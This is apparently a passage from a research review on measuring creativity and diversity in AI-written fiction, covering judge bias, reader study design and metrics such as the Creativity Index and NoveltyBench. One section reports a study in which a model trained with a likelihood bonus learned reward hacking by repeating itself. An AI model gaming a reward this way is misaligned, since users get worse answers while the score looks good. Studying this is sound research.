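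The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of cases. In 96% of those reversals, the model used at least one criterion to favor one text under the correct labels and the other under the swapped labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien words when they were labeled as his, then called them excessive when they were labeled as AI-written. A model judge's reasons are therefore poor evidence of what determined its choice. Haverals and Martin didn't ask people for reasons, so their experiment can't show whether people's reasons change in the same way.

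### What blinding leaves in place

Readers who aren't told which text is AI-generated can still guess. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues had 15 keen readers compare human and AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. Readers identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, about as often as chance, yet they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. Their belief about who translated it could have influenced their preference, or they could have assumed that the version they liked was the human one.

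The same problem could affect the fine-tuning experiment. Experts may have marked down the prompted excerpts because they recognised them as AI, and tuning would then have raised their opinion partly by hiding the source. Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 19% to 58%, which is about five times the effect of a correct label on Haverals and Martin's readers. But MFA writers could be more prejudiced than the general public.

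Blinding also leaves a reader's tastes intact, and training on restrained literary prose is a reliable way to please readers who like it.

### A reader study that could separate the explanations

Reconstruction-trained models should be compared mainly with a control trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the experiment that tuned models on one author's books, SFT was the treatment, and it did well enough to show that beating a model that hasn't been fine-tuned is a weak test.

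The texts should be long enough for early choices to have consequences. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, each reader read 8,000-word openings (about 30 book pages) in both translations, and other readers would probably do the same if paid. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book than the human ones did, so a single page could easily give the wrong impression. The study's procedure is a good one to follow, but it can't test how well a book is constructed, because both translations of a novel have the same plot.

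The briefs should be short and far from the subjects of the training texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave each tuned model a summary of a passage by the author it was trained on, which is the easiest case for imitation. A harder test would be to ask the model trained on Annie Ernaux for a country-house mystery, in a sentence or two that leaves the crime, the clues and the solution open. If its advantage disappeared, the model had probably learned Ernaux's manner and subjects rather than how to build a story.

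Readers should answer separate questions about the prose and the construction of the plot. "Could you have worked out who did it?" is much easier to check against the text than "Which is better written?", and the result for the missing letter suggests that people stick to standards they can check. Different readers could answer each kind of question, so that liking the prose doesn't affect judgments of the plot.

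Expert readers should also give reasons for their preferences before learning anything about the source of the texts. People who don't know which system wrote which text could then sort those reasons by whether they concern wording or construction. Asking readers to guess who wrote each text after they state a preference would show whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

Each pair needs several readers to distinguish evenly matched texts from differences in taste. Ferstler and colleagues paid $110 per book for about four hours' work, which included a second, closer reading. At that rate, three readers for each of the 85 pairs suggested earlier would cost about $28,000. If a reconstruction-trained model tied with its SFT control on sentences but beat it on construction, on briefs unlike either model's training texts, that would suggest better judgment.

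## Novelty and diversity metrics: detecting copying and sameness

A good reader study can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a program can count word sequences for almost nothing. Experimenters use these counts to check whether a model copies its training texts or keeps writing the same thing. The counts work well for detecting verbatim copying and repetition, but poorly for judging creativity. In one careful test, a program ranked expressions by rarity, and professional writers judged only about one in eleven of the rarest to be creative.

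### Three measurements on a small example

Papers use "novelty" and "diversity" loosely, which makes three measurements easy to confuse. Novelty is how much a text differs from a body of earlier texts. Variety within a text depends only on how much that text repeats itself. Diversity across outputs is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other.

Novelty and variety usually count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words in a row. For a text $x$ and a corpus $C$,

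$$\text{unseen}_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } x \text{ that never occur in } C}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } x}$$

$$\text{distinct-}n(x) = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in } x}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } x}$$

To compare $m$ outputs, a program turns each one into a list of numbers $v_i$ and averages the similarity of every pair:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

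The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. With simple word counts, it is 0 when two texts share no words.

Suppose the corpus contains only the author's sentence "The lamp guttered low as Maud laid the stopped watch upon the table." The table shows scores for four short texts, based on two-word sequences.

| Text | Unseen in the corpus | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter version ("...laid the crumpled letter upon the table") | 25% | 1.00 |
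| Letter version with its words in reverse order | 100% | 1.00 |
| Watch version ("Maud put the doctor's watch down...") | 100% | 1.00 |
| "The watch had stopped", written three times | 100% | 0.36 |

The unseen share correctly identifies the letter version as a near copy. But the reversed sentence, which is gibberish, gets the same scores as the watch version.

Suppose a model writes three endings: "Maud accused the doctor", "Maud accused the butler" and "The doctor accused Maud". Each has only unseen two-word sequences and no repeated words, so the measures in the table can't show how alike the endings are. If the lists of numbers are word counts, the pairs have similarities of 0.75, 1 and 0.75, for an average of 0.83. The first and third endings score 1 even though Maud and the doctor swap roles. Most researchers instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a model trained to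 give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Embeddings handle such cases better, but their scores are much harder to interpret.

### The Creativity Index

The idea of treating novelty as a measure of creativity became popular through the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. The Index measures how much of a text a program could rebuild from snippets found on the web. For each length $n$, $\mathrm{uniq}(x,n)$ is the share of words in the text that don't belong to any matching sequence of $n$ words or more. The Index adds up these shares over a range of lengths, starting at some minimum $L$:

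$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L}\mathrm{uniq}(x, n)$$

The letter version shares an eight-word run and a three-word run ("upon the table") with the author's sentence. 2 of its 13 words fall outside matches of three words or more, so $\mathrm{uniq}(x,3)$ is 15%. At $n=5$ the three-word run no longer counts, so $\mathrm{uniq}$ rises to 38%. From $n=9$ the eight-word run doesn't count either, and $\mathrm{uniq}$ is 100%.

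When checked against 900 million web documents, writing by professional authors and historical figures scored 66% higher on average than writing by models such as ChatGPT. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30% when the program counted only exact matches, but by only 9% when it also counted close paraphrases. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had converged on certain phrasings people like, which fits the smaller drop. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or original made no measurable difference to its score.

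The Index also varies a lot among books written by humans. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, and readers would disagree about whether creativity or vocabulary explains the difference.

The choice of corpus is a more serious limit. A model trained on texts that the corpus lacks can copy from them and still look original. Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, whose training data was newer and partly private, so they compared its output with text written by other recent models instead. The problem would also affect Gurung and Lapata's planner, which learned from novels published in 2024 or later. An older web corpus would contain few sentences from those novels, so a chapter that copied phrases from them could still score well.

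### What professional writers call creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether writers find rare word sequences creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, each write 25 passages from summaries of them. Both models' training data is public, so the researchers could measure novelty against the texts each model had learned from.

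A program split every passage at its punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers from a pool of 26 professionals then read each passage closely. For each highlighted expression, they said whether it made sense by itself, whether it made sense in the passage, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three. The study collected 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions, including those from a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

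The researchers scored rarity as perplexity, which they calculated from counts in the training data. The study of model judges instead used a language model's predictions to calculate its surprise score. For each word, a program finds the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs in the training data, then checks how often the word follows that run. If "laid the stopped" occurs 40 times and "watch" follows it 10 times, the probability of "watch" is 0.25.

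Writers were more likely to call rarer expressions creative, and each standard deviation of rarity multiplied the odds by 1.96. But expressions in the rarest quarter were not rated creative 91% of the time, and 79% of them were not rated creative by any writer. The metric also missed creative expressions made of common words. About a quarter of creative expressions were less rare than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner.

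The results are compatible because creative expressions are uncommon. If an expression of average rarity has a 5% chance of being called creative, multiplying the odds by 1.96 raises that chance to only about 9%. A metric can therefore be clearly associated with creativity even when most of the expressions it ranks highly are not creative.

The writers also disagreed more than the paper's agreement figure suggests. The paper reports a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, using a version that assumes a writer answering at random would call half of all expressions novel. That kappa corresponds to agreement on 89% of expressions. But the writers called only 7% of expressions novel, and two people who each said "novel" at random that often would agree on 87%. By my estimate, the usual formula would give a kappa of roughly 0.15. If the writers agreed so little beyond chance, no metric could predict their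 individual opinions well, but that doesn't explain why so many rare expressions struck none of them as novel.

In the human passages, rarer expressions were just as likely as common ones to make sense in context. In the models' passages, the odds that an expression made sense fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2 with each standard deviation increase in rarity. GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored very high for rarity but didn't fit its passage. So if reconstruction training made a model's wording rarer, that could be an improvement or just more phrases that don't fit.

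A model judge may be slightly better than word counts at detecting novelty. In 450 comparisons between human and AI imitations of famous authors, GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. But every pair had one human text and one AI text, so either score might have predicted preferences mainly by distinguishing human writing from AI writing. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the Index and readers' ratings of creativity in a combined set of human and AI stories. GPT-5 was also much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context than at finding novel ones, so it can't be relied on to filter out nonsense.

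### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity by counting two answers as equivalent if a user who had seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent, however few words they share.

The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers this way and trained a small model to do the same. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs, though the paper's appendix gives 71%. The main score, $\text{distinct}_k$, is the number of groups of equivalent answers among $k$ attempts at a prompt. Maud's three short endings would probably form two groups, because changing the culprit from the doctor to the butler keeps the plot the same, but having the doctor accuse Maud changes it.

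Because a model can produce many different bad answers, the benchmark also has a utility score:

$$U_k = \frac{a_1u_1 + p\,a_2u_2 + p^2a_3u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1}a_ku_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, scored by a reward model, and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is $p$, set at 0.8. Suppose three answers have quality scores of 8, 9 and 6. If all three are different, the utility is 7.8. If the second repeats the first, it contributes nothing and the utility drops to 4.9.

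The table shows results for a few of the 20 models, with ten attempts at each prompt. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave by far the most varied answers but had lower utility than GPT-4o, so presumably much of its variety was of little use. Diversity could easily fall as a model gets better, simply because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes.

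Eight of the paper's authors also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than the leading models. But when the researchers left earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the human group. The models could produce other answers but rarely did in independent attempts. Comparisons of diversity before and after training therefore have to use the same sampling method.

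### How similar is too similar?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used mean pairwise similarity on a much larger scale. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared their embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Some responses shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

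In the paper, responses to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gap between that range and 0.8 is expected, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whoever writes them.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. So some real sameness remains, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses share an idea. The current version of *Artificial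 Hivemind* says the unrelated responses are only a guide to the scale.

Reading the responses for content is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, some of them released in 2026, for metaphors about time, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of responses. *Artificial Hivemind* had described two main clusters, a river and a weaver, but in the responses its authors shared, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but the newer models' average similarity across all the topics was still about 0.8.

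Neither study has a human baseline, so we don't know how much of this concentration is specific to models. People may also converge on the same metaphors, as they have compared time to a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

In their experiment with different prompts, asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, though the most common idea did become less dominant. A large increase in embedding diversity after training might therefore mostly reflect more varied wording.

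### Repetition that a simple count catches

Distinct-$n$ is a crude measure, but it works very well for one kind of failure. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, researchers trained a small Qwen model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. They then added a bonus for responses that the original model found likely:

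$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right) = \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request without the extra instructions, $y$ is the model's own response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The researchers hoped the bonus would preserve answer quality, since the original model should assign high probability to sensible answers.

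| Training | Different two-token sequences, as a share of all | Length in tokens | Quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 485 | 3.98 |
| Bonus for likely text | 0.177 | 1,677 | 1.91 |
| Bonus only within a set range of likelihood | 0.698 | 550 | 4.01 |

The model learned to repeat itself because a phrase becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times. By a rough calculation, the long responses contained about 300 different two-token sequences, fewer than the 345 or so in the much shorter originals, so length can't explain the drop in distinct-$n$. In general, though, comparing distinct-$n$ for texts of different lengths can be misleading, because longer texts always repeat more. The successful fix, in the table's last row, gave no reward to responses more likely than the original model's ordinary answer to the request.

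This count would miss some kinds of bad answers. When the researchers rewarded only the checkable instructions, quality fell to 2.16 as the average response shrank to 152 tokens, which leaves little room for repetition.

The experiment isn't evidence that reconstruction training causes the same problem, because the bonus rewarded the likelihood of the model's own response, whereas Gurung and Lapata's reward depends on a human author's chapter. Their planner did produce repetitive plans, however, so distinct-$n$ is worth calculating for the plans as well as the finished chapters.

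### What these measures could show about reconstruction training

None of the four training experiments appears to have measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Gurung and Lapata's word counts for next-chapter prediction measure variety within a chapter and the chapter's overlap with the notes, so they couldn't show whether the planner kept producing the same kind of scene.

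The nearest evidence comes from the Codenames experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, although that game hides target words rather than a human-made text. Before and after training, each model wrote 100 lists of ten words meant to be as unrelated as possible. For the smallest model, the share of distinct words among all 1,000 fell from 20% to 10%, while the average difference in meaning between words within a list only fell from 0.55 to 0.54. The lists had become much more alike, though each was almost as varied as before. The share of distinct words rose slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model, so training doesn't always reduce it.

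Rewarding correct guesses is likely to reduce diversity somewhat. Suppose that, given the same clues, the doctor is the killer in 50% of mysteries, the butler in 30% and the niece in 20%. A model that names them in those proportions will be right 38% of the time, while one that always names the doctor will be right 50% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always naming the doctor, whereas SFT would teach it the proportions. Rewards based on perplexity are less extreme, because a plan can mention several possibilities, but they could still favour the most common kind of plot. Each mystery might be good, even better than before, but someone who read twenty of them would get bored by the repetition.

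Less diversity is therefore only weak evidence that a model is imitating its training novels. Low overlap with the corpus is also weak evidence that it isn't, since a model can retell a novel's plot entirely in new words, or end every chapter on a revelation because its training novels did. Checking for copied plots requires something closer to NoveltyBench's test of equivalence, applied between the model's stories and the training texts. Any two country-house mysteries will share some phrases and plot devices, so the model's overlap with the training texts also needs to be compared with that of human-written mysteries it never saw.

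The strongest pattern against imitation would combine all three kinds of evidence, with a model trained by SFT on the same texts as the control:

- Blinded readers prefer the reconstruction-trained model's stories to the control's.
- Its stories overlap with the training texts no more than unseen human novels do, in plot as well as wording.
- Its attempts at one prompt contain at least as many different workable ideas as the control's attempts.

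Checking which work readers prefer helps rule out novelty that is only nonsense. The overlap check helps detect borrowed sentences and plots, and the count of workable ideas helps detect one successful formula used every time. These measures could still miss a habit as general as ending on a revelation, so an experimenter should also count such habits, as Li and colleagues did for endings in their screenplays.

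For Maud's mystery, each model could write twenty endings from the same earlier chapters. Readers could note which planted clue each solution depends on and whether the solution is fair. Suppose nearly all of the control model's fair endings relied on the stopped watch, while the reconstruction-trained model's fair endings also used the muddy boot or the misdated letter well. Closer imitation of the author's chapter would not easily explain that difference.
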